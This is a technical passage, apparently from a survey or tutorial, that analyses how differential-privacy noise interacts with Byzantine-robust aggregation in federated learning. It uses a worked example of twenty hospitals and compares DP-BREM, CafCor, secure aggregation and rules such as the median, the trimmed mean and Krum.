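The threshold C limits the influence of each record, for privacy, and the threshold τ limits the influence of each client, for robustness. A Byzantine client can shift the average by at most τ/n from its starting point in one round.

The sensitivity stays low because clipping two vectors to a fixed length never increases the distance between them. The momentum is a weighted average of past gradients whose weights add up to at most 1. So if replacing a record changes each gradient by at most 2C/m, it changes both the momentum and the sum in step 4 by at most 2C/m. For the hospitals, this gives the 0.00024 in the table. The aggregation rule also receives updates without added noise, although it compares them with a reference that contains the previous round's noise.

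Gu and colleagues compare the resulting convergence bound with that of local noise. Let ρ be the spread of the honest updates and s the noise on the sum of the updates, relative to C. Apart from constants and a common factor of 1/√(nT), the two bounds are

local noise: (ρ + √d · s) · √(1 + f)

DP-BREM: ρ · √(1 + f + √d · s)

Local noise multiplies the damage from Byzantine clients. In DP-BREM, the effects of noise and Byzantine clients add inside the square root instead. For the hospitals, √d · s is 0.48, which is small compared with f = 4.

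The proof of the DP-BREM bound assumes that the honest clients' momentum vectors are independent draws from one distribution, which is rarely true. A children's hospital and a cancer centre, for example, would have systematically different gradients. In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) point out this assumption, call it unrealistic and say that the resulting rate contradicts a known lower bound.

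With a fixed privacy budget, s must grow as √T, so the whole DP-BREM bound shrinks as T^(−1/4). The bound therefore implies that enough rounds would bring the error to zero, even with noise and Byzantine clients present, which no private algorithm can achieve under a fixed budget.

The privacy guarantee does not depend on this assumption. However, hospitals that use random batches should check whether sampling gives them the privacy amplification that Gu and colleagues count. The usual argument for amplification is that a record is probably absent from any given update. That argument does not apply directly here, because a record that enters one batch stays in the client's momentum for many later rounds. The twenty hospitals avoid this problem because they use all their records in every round.

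The experiments are better evidence for DP-BREM than the bound, because they used data that differed between clients. Gu and colleagues trained on three image collections with ε between 1 and 4 and δ = 0.000001, under four attacks. Without Byzantine clients, DP-BREM was almost as accurate as a simpler private method that only clips each client's update before averaging. As the Byzantine share grew, DP-BREM lost the least accuracy of the methods tested, while the version with local noise dropped sharply. The median with central noise did poorly even without an attack, as its sensitivity would suggest.

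Choosing τ is difficult because the best value depends on the attack, which the server doesn't know in advance. Gu and colleagues tested 20% Byzantine clients at ε = 4 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy from 6% to 44% against an attack that sends updates far from the honest ones, but reduced it from 55% to 48% against one that stays close to them.

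### With a trusted server, privacy and robustness can help each other

*Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) proves that when one trusted party holds all the data, a sufficiently private procedure that rarely fails is automatically robust.

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Suppose a procedure with ε = 1 gives a bad answer on clean data with probability one in a million. If an attacker corrupts ten records, the probability of a bad answer is at most e^10/1,000,000, or about 2%.

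This needs a very small failure probability and a δ that is zero or exponentially small. With δ = 0.00001, the ten changes could add another 0.13 to the probability of a bad answer.

Conversely, *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) turns a robust estimator into a private one. The method scores each possible answer by the number of records someone would have to change before the robust estimator gave roughly that answer, then draws an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score). Replacing one record changes every score by at most 1, so the probabilities change little. The result is accurate because a robust estimator moves far only if many records change, and distant answers therefore get high scores and tiny probabilities.

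Neither result carries over to local noise. Georgiev and Hopkins consider an attacker who corrupts the input to a procedure that a trusted party runs correctly. With local noise, the clients run the private step themselves, so a Byzantine client can skip it and send any vector. The factor e^(kε) therefore does not limit the damage.

A trusted server can check the updates for outliers before adding noise, so the attacker gains nothing from the noise. Under local noise, the attacker can hide malicious updates within the spread of the noisy ones, as the 0.3σ shift of the median shows. Allouah and colleagues proved in their 2023 work on the trilemma that no aggregation rule removes this effect entirely.

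Even with a trusted server, differential privacy only directly limits the influence of a single unit of privacy, which here is one record. One Byzantine hospital controls 10,000 records, so at ε = 2 per record the factor bounding its influence would be e^20,000, which is too large to give any useful protection. Robustness against whole hospitals would have to come from client-level privacy or a separate robust aggregation rule.

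### Splitting the noise among clients

Clients who don't trust the server can use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of their updates. In the common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks hide each update and cancel in the sum.

The clients can then each add part of the noise. The hospitals' sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.0048, because one record can change the sum by 0.0002. If each of the 20 hospitals adds 1/20 of the variance, the standard deviation of its own noise is only 0.0011. That is too little to protect a single hospital's update, but the server never receives an update on its own.

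This calculation fails if some hospitals do not add their share. If four Byzantine hospitals left theirs out, the others' ε would rise from 2 to about 2.2 by the closed formula. Byzantine hospitals could also add the noise as agreed and then subtract it from the published sum, since they know what they added. The honest hospitals therefore have to supply the full variance themselves, so each hospital's share is 1/(n − f) instead of 1/n. In the example, each adds 1/16 of the variance, or noise of 0.0012. If all 20 comply, the sum carries 12% more noise than it needs.

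Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, give a general rule for n clients: each adds 1/(n − t) of the required noise variance if t clients may collude, or 1/(n − t − s) if up to s others may also drop out. Allowing for collusion adds little extra noise when t is a small fraction of n. When t = n − 1, every client must add the full noise, and in their tests accuracy fell by up to 70 percentage points. Most of the systems they reviewed that add noise to gradients do not account for collusion.

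Robustness is the larger problem because the server receives only a sum, so it cannot compare updates or remove a suspicious one. This leaves it with plain averaging, which a single Byzantine client can defeat. Computing a median under encryption is possible in principle, but Allouah and colleagues explain that encryption methods need little computation for sums and much more for comparisons, especially on vectors with many entries.

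Gu and colleagues get round this with DP-BREM+, a version for a server that the clients do not trust with their data. It works because centred clipping is a calculation on one update at a time, followed by a sum:

- Each client subtracts last round's public aggregate from its momentum, clips the difference to τ, and distributes encrypted shares of the result.
- The clients and the server check, without decrypting anything, that each difference has length at most τ. They discard any that fail.
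- The clients jointly generate one Gaussian noise vector that nobody knows or controls.
- The server learns only the sum of the valid differences plus the noise.

Since no client knows any part of the noise, nobody can leave out or subtract a share, and the honest clients don't need to add extra noise. The protocol tolerates a malicious minority. A client's work grows with f · n · d. This is 800,000 basic steps per round for the hospitals, but much more for a large network. Gu and colleagues did not run the encrypted version in their accuracy tests because it computes the same result as DP-BREM.

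Capano and colleagues found that generating the noise jointly raised the time per training step from 0.25 to 3.11 seconds on a local network, for a model of about 90,000 parameters. That may be too slow for phones, but for hospitals it would add only about five minutes to 100 rounds.

Another option is to use two servers that do not collude. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each server. The servers jointly compute the distances between all pairs of updates, but only the second server learns these distances. It runs a distance-based rule such as Krum and passes the chosen weights to the first server in hidden form. The first server learns only the weighted sum.

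The result is exactly what the rule would have produced without encryption, and the clients' communication less than doubles. But the privacy noise must still match the sensitivity of the rule, which is very high for Krum, because encryption hides the inputs but does not reduce what the output reveals about them.

### Noise that cancels between clients

Correlated noise lets the server see individual updates, so it can still run a robust rule, while most of the noise cancels in the sum. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, combine this idea with robust aggregation in an algorithm called CafCor. It works as follows:

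1. Before training, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random seed in one encrypted exchange. Twenty hospitals need 190 seeds.
2. In each round, each client averages the gradients over a batch and clips the average to length C.
3. Each pair uses its seed to generate the same Gaussian vector, with standard deviation σ_cor in each coordinate. One of the two adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it.
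4. Each client also adds independent noise of its own, with standard deviation σ_ind.
5. The client updates its momentum with the noisy gradient and sends the momentum to the server.
6. The server combines the momentum vectors with CAF, a filter that gives less weight to clients which add most to the variance in its largest direction.

Clients clip only their average gradient, so the guarantee is at client level. The hospitals can get a record-level guarantee by clipping each record's gradient instead, which reduces the sensitivity from 2C to 2C/m.

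Byzantine clients may reveal their seeds to the server, which can then subtract the corresponding noise. If q of them do, CafCor is (ε, δ)-differentially private against the server, for ε below ln(1/δ), when

((n − q)σ_cor² + σ_ind²) / (1 + σ_cor²/((f − q)σ_cor² + σ_ind²)) ≥ 16C²T ln(1/δ)/ε²

The left-hand side is the variance of independent noise that would protect a client equally well. Its numerator is large because each update contains noise from many partners. The denominator accounts for the server's ability to also add up the honest updates, which cancels all the noise that honest clients share with each other. The sum still contains each honest client's independent noise and the noise it shares with the f − q Byzantine clients that kept their seeds secret, which together have variance (f − q)σ_cor² + σ_ind² per honest client.

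If all Byzantine clients collude and σ_ind is zero, no noise is left, and the server learns the exact sum of the honest updates. If at least one Byzantine client keeps its seeds secret, the clients do not need independent noise.

For the hospitals, the left-hand side must reach 0.0048², the variance of local noise at the same budget. If none of the four Byzantine hospitals collude with the server, σ_ind can be zero and the left-hand side is 20σ_cor²/1.25 = 16σ_cor², so σ_cor = 0.0012. Each update then carries noise from 19 partners, with a total standard deviation of 0.0052. In the mean of the 16 honest updates, only the noise shared with the four Byzantine hospitals remains, because those hospitals may refuse to subtract their half. Its standard deviation is 0.0006, half of what local noise would leave in the mean.

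If all four collude and the hospitals set σ_ind equal to σ_cor, both must be 0.0016. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.0009 in the honest mean and 0.0074 in each update.

Correlated noise does not make false updates easier to spot, because the server receives each update separately, so each must be private on its own and needs noise of at least 0.0048. Correlated noise helps only after aggregation, and only if the rule keeps most honest clients and weights them nearly equally. If the rule drops an honest hospital, or the hospital loses its connection during a round, the noise it shares with the other 15 no longer cancels. The limit f should therefore leave room for dropouts.

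For client-level privacy and a well-behaved (strongly convex) loss, CafCor's proofs give the excess training loss after many rounds. Without constants and logarithms, and without the terms for differences in the clients' data, it compares with the best possible rates as follows:

| Noise | Error from privacy |
|---|---|
| Central | d/(n²ε²) |
| Correlated (CafCor) | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) |
| Local | d/(nε²) |

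With no Byzantine clients, correlated noise matches the error of central noise, and each Byzantine client raises the error by the same amount. With n = 100 and f = 5, the error is 6 times that of central noise and about a seventeenth of that of local noise. If f is a fixed share of n, the advantage over local noise stays a constant factor as n grows. For the hospitals, the formula suggests a quarter of the error of local noise, but the constants matter in such a small federation. If all four collude, correlated noise reduces the noise variance in the honest mean by only about 40%. The formula also depends on the CAF filter, since the advantage disappears with the trimmed mean.

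### How the trust assumptions compare in practice

The CafCor experiments compared the threat models directly. They used 100 clients, of which 5 or 10 were Byzantine, and trained a network of 431,080 parameters for 30 rounds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The honest clients all had similar data. The Byzantine clients used an attack called "a little is enough", which shifts updates slightly enough to pass as normal variation. The baselines used plain averaging with no Byzantine clients, once with central and once with local noise.

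| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Central noise, averaging, no attack | 83% on MNIST, 72% on Fashion-MNIST |
| Correlated noise, f = 5, no collusion with the server | the same accuracies |
| Correlated noise, f = 5, all Byzantine clients collude | 8 points lower on MNIST, almost unchanged on Fashion-MNIST |
| Correlated noise, f = 10, no collusion | slightly below central noise |
| Correlated noise, f = 10, all collude | a larger drop, mainly on MNIST |
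| Local noise, averaging, no attack | barely above 30% |

The ordering agrees with the theory, and the gap between local and correlated noise is large. But the privacy guarantees are very weak. At client level, ε was 26.4 or 27.8 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST, with δ = 0.0001. An ε of 26.4 allows an outcome to become almost 300 billion times as likely when one client's data changes, so it puts no practical limit on what an observer can learn. Even with this little privacy, the best accuracy on MNIST was 83%, whereas the small network that Capano and colleagues trained without noise or encryption reached 96.6%. The experiment shows which trust assumptions help most at a given noise level, but not that a hundred clients can train a useful model with strong client-level privacy.

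A trusted shuffler, another intermediate option, passes on the clients' messages in random order so that the server cannot tell who sent which. In their slides on CafCor, *Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) rate the shuffler's trade-off between privacy and accuracy as almost equal to that of central noise. Shuffling requires trust in whoever runs it, and it prevents the server from tracking a client's behaviour over several rounds.

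For twenty hospitals, the choice depends mainly on whether they can agree on a server to trust. If a legally accountable body can run it, central noise with centred clipping or a trimmed mean leaves the least noise. If not, DP-BREM+ gives the same accuracy but needs a complicated protocol. Correlated noise is simpler but gains little when a fifth of the hospitals may be Byzantine. Later calculations assume local noise, which protects each hospital even if all the others and the server work against it.

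## Working out how much error the noise adds to robust aggregation

With local noise, each honest hospital's update is the sum of a gradient of length at most 1 and a noise vector of length about 0.48. To judge whether training can work, the hospitals need to know how far the aggregate can be from the honest mean.

Early work applied a pass-or-fail test to aggregation rules under the added noise, and concluded that the rules fail it when the model is large. Later work replaced the test with a bound on the error. This bound is less pessimistic, and the hospitals can compute it before training starts.

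### The variance-to-norm condition

Blanchard and colleagues called a rule Byzantine-resilient if its output has, on average, a clear component along the true gradient and does not grow out of proportion to the honest updates. Nobody can check this directly, because it depends on what the Byzantine clients send. Researchers therefore relied on a condition that involves only the honest updates. Let g be the random update of an honest client and E[g] its mean, which is the true gradient. A rule meets the variance-to-norm condition if

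√(E‖g − E[g]‖²) / ‖E[g]‖ ≤ k

The numerator is the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient, and the denominator is the gradient's length. The constant k depends on the aggregation rule, n and f. If the numerator is much larger than the denominator, a Byzantine client can send a vector pointing opposite to the gradient that is no further from the other updates than an honest update would be.

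Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out what privacy noise does to this condition. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which trains on random batches.) The noise is independent of the batch, so its variance, dσ_DP², adds to the square of the numerator. They set the noise with the textbook formula for a batch of b records, σ_DP = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(bε), and the true gradient is never longer than C. Even if the batch itself caused no variation, the condition could hold only if √d · σ_DP ≤ kC, which means

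b ≥ √(8d ln(1.25/δ))/(kε)

The clipping threshold has dropped out. A smaller C reduces the noise, but it reduces the longest possible gradient by the same factor.

The consequences depend on k, and therefore on the rule:

| Rule | What the condition requires as d grows |
|---|---|
| Krum, coordinate-wise median | the batch grows at least as √(nd) |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | the batch grows as √d, or f/n shrinks as 1/√d |
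| Trimmed mean | the batch grows as √d, or f/n shrinks as 1/d |

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) averages the subset of n − f updates with the smallest maximum distance between any two updates. It has the largest k of these rules, (n − f)/(√8 · f), so the condition is easiest to meet with MDA.

Guerraoui and colleagues apply the result to ResNet-50, an image classifier with d = 25.6 million parameters. The square root of d is about 5,060, and they conclude that each client would need a batch of more than 5,000 images, which they call clearly impractical. That figure leaves out the constants. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, ε = 1 per round and δ = 0.00001, the formula for MDA gives a batch of about 35,000 images. With a batch of 5,000, MDA could tolerate only about 3.5% Byzantine clients.

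The ε in these calculations covers a single round. If the budget covers the whole run, the noise scale above the floor does not depend on the batch size, so the number of records per client matters instead. Substituting the closed formula for the hospitals' noise gives

m ≥ √(8dT ln(1/δ))/(kε)

For MDA with 20 hospitals and f = 4, k is 1.41 and each hospital needs about 3,400 records. Each has 10,000, so the condition holds as long as the gradient is close to its maximum length. To train ResNet-50 under the same budget, each hospital would need about 172,000 records.

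### An experiment with 69 parameters

Guerraoui and colleagues tested the conflict on a very small model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters. They trained it on 8,400 records from a public phishing data set and tested it on 2,655. Five of the 11 clients were Byzantine, the most that f < n/2 allows. The server used MDA, and training ran for 1,000 rounds with δ = 0.000001 per round.

The Byzantine clients used one of two attacks. In "a little is enough", they sent the honest average shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every coordinate. In the other, they sent the honest average multiplied by −0.1. For comparison, the researchers also ran training with plain averaging and no attack. They repeated every run five times.

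| Batch size | Noise only | Attack only | Noise and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | training suffers badly | – | – |
| 50 | almost no effect | almost no effect | MDA protects noticeably less well |
| 500 | no effect | no effect | no effect |

A batch of 10 was enough to train the model without noise or attacks, but training took a batch of 50 with either one and 500 with both.

The condition roughly predicts this pattern. With these settings it requires b · ε to be at least about 207, and ε is below 1, so it cannot hold with batches of 10 or 50. It can hold with a batch of 500 only if ε is at least 0.42 and the gradient is as long as clipping allows.

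Guerraoui and colleagues found that slightly more noise made the model slightly worse, with no point at which training suddenly collapsed. They had predicted this for convex losses like this one, but a condition that either holds or fails does not capture a gradual decline. The experiment is also an extreme case, since nearly half the clients were Byzantine. MDA's k was 0.42 there, compared with 1.41 for the twenty hospitals.

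### Failing the test does not mean failing to train

The same group later proved a stronger negative result in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021). Once clients add any Gaussian noise, no rule meets the variance-to-norm condition throughout training. Near a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so the ratio on the left-hand side grows without limit for any k. This holds for every ε and batch size, even for a model with one parameter.

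If the condition fails for every private system, it cannot separate the workable ones from the rest. The follow-up relaxed it by requiring the inequality only where the true gradient is longer than some threshold η. Training then reaches a point where the gradient's length is about η, after enough rounds, and the theory covers nothing beyond that. The threshold is the length of the noise vector divided by k, provided that the noise is the only source of variation. For the hospitals, with a noise vector of length 0.48, this gives:

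| Rule | k for n = 20, f = 4 | Threshold η |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 4.6 |

Clipped gradients have length at most 1, so for the median and Krum the relaxed condition never applies.

The median does better than that here. When four hospitals send very large values, the shift of about 0.0015 per coordinate calculated earlier adds up to a vector of length 0.15 over 10,000 coordinates, far below 1.9. The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary, so a rule that fails it may still work well.

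The follow-up's experiments support this. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a network with 79,510 parameters on Fashion-MNIST for up to 300 rounds. They used 15 clients, 3 or 6 of them Byzantine, and varied the batch size from 25 to 1,500, the per-round ε from 0.05 to 0.2, the attack and the aggregation rule. Including similar runs on MNIST, they did 2,295 runs.

Without noise or attacks, the network reached an accuracy of 84 to 85%, and with noise alone it came close to 80% for most batch sizes. With both noise and attacks, the clients needed a batch size of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy they reached with noise alone at a batch size of about 50. In the hardest setting, with six Byzantine clients using the "a little is enough" attack and ε = 0.05, accuracy stayed well below 60% even at a batch size of 1,500. However, some runs that violated even the relaxed condition reached reasonable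 accuracy.

Guerraoui and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the known attacks may be weaker than the worst possible one, so good accuracy against them does not prove safety. The other is that the condition is not tight, which is why a better criterion is needed. A note at the start of the follow-up now directs readers to the 2023 analysis by Allouah and colleagues, who call the older criterion restrictive and use a different one.

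### Robust averaging

The newer criterion bounds the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust averaging if, for any n vectors x_1, …, x_n and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · λ_max(Σ_S)

Here x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S, and Σ_S is their covariance matrix. The spectral norm of Σ_S is its largest eigenvalue, λ_max(Σ_S), which is the variance in the direction in which the vectors vary most. The robustness coefficient κ depends on the aggregation rule, n and f.

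The bound has to hold for every set S because the server does not know which n − f clients are honest. Whichever they are, their own spread limits the error. The definition contains no probabilities and, unlike the older condition, does not assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. It therefore still applies when the clients have different kinds of patients, as a children's hospital and a cancer centre do.

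The honest values in the five-client example, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, have a variance of 0.0325. With n = 5 and f = 1, the smallest κ that Allouah and colleagues prove is 1.78, so the aggregate lies within √(1.78 × 0.0325) = 0.24 of the honest mean, whatever the fifth client sends. With the noise from that example, the variance is 8.6 and the bound rises to 3.9, sixteen times as large.

No rule has to pass anything for this bound to apply. More noise gives a larger error, gradually, as in the experiments.

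### Where κ comes from

The value 1.78 comes from the formula

κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²

Allouah and colleagues prove it for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). This rule averages the group of n − f updates whose covariance has the smallest spectral norm. Finding that group means checking every possible one, which takes far too long for large federations. The next section covers rules that need less computation.

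The proof compares the group that SMEA picks with the group of honest clients. Each has n − f members, and at most f members of each are missing from the other. The two averages differ only because of these mismatched updates, which cannot lie very far from their own group's average because each adds to that group's variance. The covariance of the group that SMEA picks has a spectral norm no larger than that of the honest group, since otherwise SMEA would have picked the honest group. Adding up the contributions of at most 2f mismatched updates gives the factor 4f/(n − f).

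The squared factor corrects for the two groups having different centres. It is close to 1 when f is small and grows without limit as f approaches n/2, because the two groups may share as few as n − 2f members.

Dividing the numerators and denominators by n shows that κ depends only on the Byzantine share f/n. It is 1.78 whether 1 of 5 clients, 4 of 20 or 200 of 1,000 are Byzantine. Adding clients therefore does not reduce κ if the Byzantine share stays the same, though it does reduce the other factor in the bound.

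### How much the noise adds to the spread

The older condition measures spread by the average squared distance between an update and the mean, which equals the trace of the covariance (the sum of the variances over all d coordinates). Each coordinate of the noise has variance σ_DP², so the noise adds dσ_DP² to the trace. For the hospitals this is 10,000 × 0.0048² = 0.23, which is the square of the noise vector's length, 0.48.

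Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, σ_DP² = 0.000023, but it adds more than that to the spectral norm. The bound uses the covariance of the 16 updates that the server receives, in the direction where they vary most. The increase would be about σ_DP² only if there were far more honest clients than parameters.

One such direction is that of a single hospital's noise vector, which has length 0.48. The other 15 noise vectors are almost perpendicular to it, as random vectors in 10,000 dimensions nearly always are. So in this direction, one update lies 0.48 from the centre and the others lie close to the centre. The variance is about 0.48²/16 = 0.0144, which is 625 times σ_DP².

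The most extreme direction combines several noise vectors and has a slightly larger variance. Random matrix theory gives its size. The n − f noise vectors form a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with d rows and n − f columns, and such a matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most about σ_DP(√d + √(n − f)). Squaring this and dividing by n − f gives the noise's contribution to the spectral norm:

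σ_DP² · (1 + √(d/(n − f)))²

For the hospitals, √(10,000/16) is 25, so the contribution is 0.0048² × (1 + 25)² = 0.0156. The standard deviation in the worst direction is the square root of this, 0.125.

Boudou and colleagues use an expression of the same order. They prefer the spectral norm on the grounds that the trace grows with the dimension and the spectral norm does not. But in small federations, where d is much larger than n − f, the spectral norm also grows in proportion to d and is smaller than the trace by a factor of about n − f. For the hospitals the factor is 0.23/0.0156, or about 15, not 10,000. With 1,000 honest clients and the same model, it would be about 580.

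A more careful calculation cannot improve on this, because 16 updates span at most 15 directions once their mean is subtracted. The trace is divided among those directions, so at least one of them accounts for at least a fifteenth of it.

The same argument helps with rules that researchers have analysed using the trace. Allouah and colleagues note that such a rule also satisfies the spectral definition, with a coefficient up to d times as large. In a small federation, the coefficient grows by a factor of at most n − f − 1, because the trace is at most n − f − 1 times the spectral norm. For the hospitals, that factor is at most 15.

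### The error for the twenty hospitals

The hospitals can now calculate the largest distance between the aggregate and the honest mean:

deviation ≤ √κ · σ_DP · (1 + √(d/(n − f)))

With f = 4, √κ is 1.33, so the bound is 1.33 × 0.125 = 0.17. If the same κ multiplied the trace instead, the bound would be 1.33 × 0.48 = 0.64.

The honest mean also has an error, because it contains the average of 16 noise vectors, which has length 0.48/√16 = 0.12. The aggregate can therefore be up to 0.29 from the average of the clipped gradients if the two errors point in the same direction.

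The noise in the honest mean is independent from round to round, so it partly cancels over time if the learning rate is small. The deviation can point the same way in every round, because the Byzantine hospitals choose it. An error of 0.17 that always opposes the gradient does more harm than a random error of the same length.

When d is much larger than n − f, the 1 in the brackets hardly matters and the deviation is about √κ times the noise in the honest mean. Both errors then grow as √d, so their ratio stays the same as the model gets larger. With the trace, the deviation would be √κ · √(n − f) times the noise in the honest mean, or 5.3 times instead of 1.4 for the hospitals.

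The next table repeats the calculation for other limits on the number of Byzantine hospitals, with the noise scale fixed at 0.0048. The last column adds the noise in the honest mean.

| Byzantine hospitals f | κ | Deviation from the honest mean, at most | Total error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 5.25 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
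| 8 | 24 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 99 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Almost all of the increase comes from κ. The other factor, the standard deviation in the worst direction, rises only from 0.115 to 0.150 between f = 1 and f = 9, as fewer honest updates remain.

The hospitals choose the limit f in advance. A higher f increases the error bound even if nobody cheats, because the bound depends on how many Byzantine clients the rule allows for. Raising f from 4 to 6 adds about 0.14 to the total error, and raising it from 6 to 8 adds about 0.41.

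### When the guarantee becomes empty

The average of the clipped gradients has length at most C = 1, so a server that ignored every update and always output zero would be within 1 of it. At f = 9 the bound on the deviation is 1.5, which is looser than the bound of 1 for always outputting zero. The condition f < n/2 permits nine Byzantine hospitals out of twenty, but with this much noise the theory gives no useful guarantee against them.

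The guarantee can be useless well before that. An aggregate points downhill if its error is shorter than the true gradient, because the error then cannot cancel it. With f = 4, this is certain only while the average gradient is longer than 0.29. Early in training, when most records' gradients point in similar directions, the average may be longer than that. Later it shrinks, and once it is shorter than 0.29, the Byzantine hospitals may be able to stall training or push it back. The model can still be useful, but this limits how close training can get to the minimum.

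The deviation bound grows with model size. With f = 4 and everything else unchanged, it reaches 1 at about 386,000 parameters, so the 431,080-parameter network in the CafCor experiments would be too large for the hospitals. With the trace-based bound, the limit would be about 24,000 parameters. For ResNet-50, the spectral bound is about 8, so every honest update would be almost pure noise and the guarantee would be meaningless.

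Hospitals with a larger model have few options. They can accept a larger ε, lower f, or collect more records, since σ_DP shrinks as 1/m. They can also train for fewer rounds, since the deviation grows as √T under a fixed privacy budget. A later section covers the number of rounds together with momentum.

### How far to trust the figures

The bound of 0.17 uses the typical size of a Gaussian matrix, not a worst case. The proof by Allouah and colleagues estimates the noise's contribution to the spectral norm as 36σ_DP²(1 + d/(n − f)), which is cruder but easier to work with. For the hospitals this is 0.52, more than twice the trace of 0.23, although the spectral norm can never exceed the trace. The constant 36 doesn't matter in a result about how the error scales, but it makes the estimate too loose for planning. The estimate is smaller than the trace only if there are at least 37 honest clients.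 For small federations, it is better to use the formula with (1 + √(d/(n − f)))², or to simulate the noise and compute the largest eigenvalue, which takes seconds.

To see whether an attacker can get near the bound, suppose that the four Byzantine hospitals all send the honest mean plus the same vector v. In a group of these four and 12 honest hospitals, the false updates add a variance of (4 × 12/16²) · ‖v‖², or 0.19‖v‖², in the direction of v. This stays below the honest spectral norm of 0.0156 as long as v is shorter than about 0.29. SMEA's selection rule then doesn't favor the honest group, and if it keeps all four false updates, they move the average by up to 0.29/4, or about 0.07.

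This simple attack reaches a little under half of the bound. The false updates don't look suspicious, because they lie 0.29 from the centre, while the honest ones lie about 0.48 away. The attackers can also choose the direction of v, for instance directly against the gradient.

Boudou and colleagues proved a more general upper bound on how much the final model can change when one honest record changes. It contains the term √κ · σ_DP · √(1 + d/(n − f)), which is nearly the deviation calculated above. They also constructed an attack on SMEA that produces a change of the same order, so the product of √κ and the noise is a real effect under this rule, not just an artefact of the proof. The attack works when the Byzantine share stays above some minimum and the privacy guarantee is weak enough for the Byzantine clients to tell whether a particular record is present. The result does not determine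 the constants.

### Adding the differences between hospitals

The calculation so far leaves out the spread that comes from differences between the hospitals' data.

The relevant measure is again the variance in the worst direction, whose square root Allouah and colleagues call G_cov. The usual heterogeneity G adds up the variance over all directions, so it is never smaller than G_cov. If 16 hospitals differ by similar amounts in 15 independent directions, G is nearly four times G_cov, and using G would considerably overstate the problem.

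The standard deviations from the two sources add at most directly:

deviation ≤ √κ · (G_cov + σ_DP · (1 + √(d/(n − f))))

If the hospitals' gradients have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the direction where they differ most, the bound for f = 4 rises from 0.17 to 1.33 × (0.1 + 0.125) = 0.30. The true figure is usually lower, because the noise and the data rarely vary most in the same direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the larger standard deviation alone determines the spectral norm and the bound stays at 0.17.

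Privacy settings affect only the second term in the brackets. More records or a larger ε would shrink the noise, but would not reduce G_cov or the error that Byzantine hospitals can cause by posing as honest hospitals with unusual patients. Once the noise term is well below G_cov, raising ε further does little to reduce the total error. The hospitals cannot measure G_cov exactly without revealing some information about their data, but they can estimate it from public or synthetic data before they fix ε and f.

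## Choosing the aggregation rule when updates are noisy

The error bound of 0.17 for the twenty hospitals holds for SMEA, which must examine every possible group of honest clients. Most systems use rules that need less computation, and noise affects these rules in very different ways. The calculations below compare them on the hospital example, with a noise scale of 0.0048 and 10,000 parameters. They assume that honest updates differ only in their noise and that the Byzantine hospitals know the honest mean.

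### Median and trimmed mean

Computing the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean takes little more computation than sorting d short lists. Of the two, only the trimmed mean requires a value for f.

The median and trimmed mean never fall when an input rises, so a Byzantine client does the most harm by sending an extreme value in each coordinate. If four hospitals send extremely high values, the median shifts up by about 0.3σ, as calculated earlier. The trimmed mean removes those four values but also the four smallest honest ones, and the remaining 12 average 0.40σ above the centre.

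Over 10,000 coordinates, these shifts form a vector of length 0.15 for the median and 0.19 for the trimmed mean. The attackers can choose the direction of the shift in each coordinate, for instance to oppose the gradient.

The squared shifts add up over all coordinates, so the squared error is proportional to the trace of the covariance. Allouah and colleagues note in their CafCor work that the median and trimmed mean satisfy the robust-averaging bound only in this weaker form, with the trace in place of the spectral norm.

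### Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median

Krum treats each update as a single point. It scores an update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and outputs the update with the lowest score. It requires f as an input, and its running time grows as n²d because it compares every pair of updates.

This comparison fails when the updates are noisy. The hospitals' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so two honest updates are about 0.68 apart, while a point at the honest mean is only about 0.46 from each honest update. A false update near that mean therefore looks more typical than any honest one.

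Suppose the four Byzantine hospitals all send the honest mean plus a vector v. The 14 nearest neighbours of each false update are its three copies, at distance zero, and 11 honest updates at a squared distance of 0.22 + ‖v‖², so its score is 11 × (0.22 + ‖v‖²). An honest update scores about 14 × 0.46 = 6.4. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so it picks a false one as long as v is shorter than about 0.6. A single Byzantine hospital acting alone could use a v of length nearly 0.5. Even without an attack, Krum outputs one hospital's update, whose noise has length 0.48, whereas the noise in the honest mean has length 0.12.

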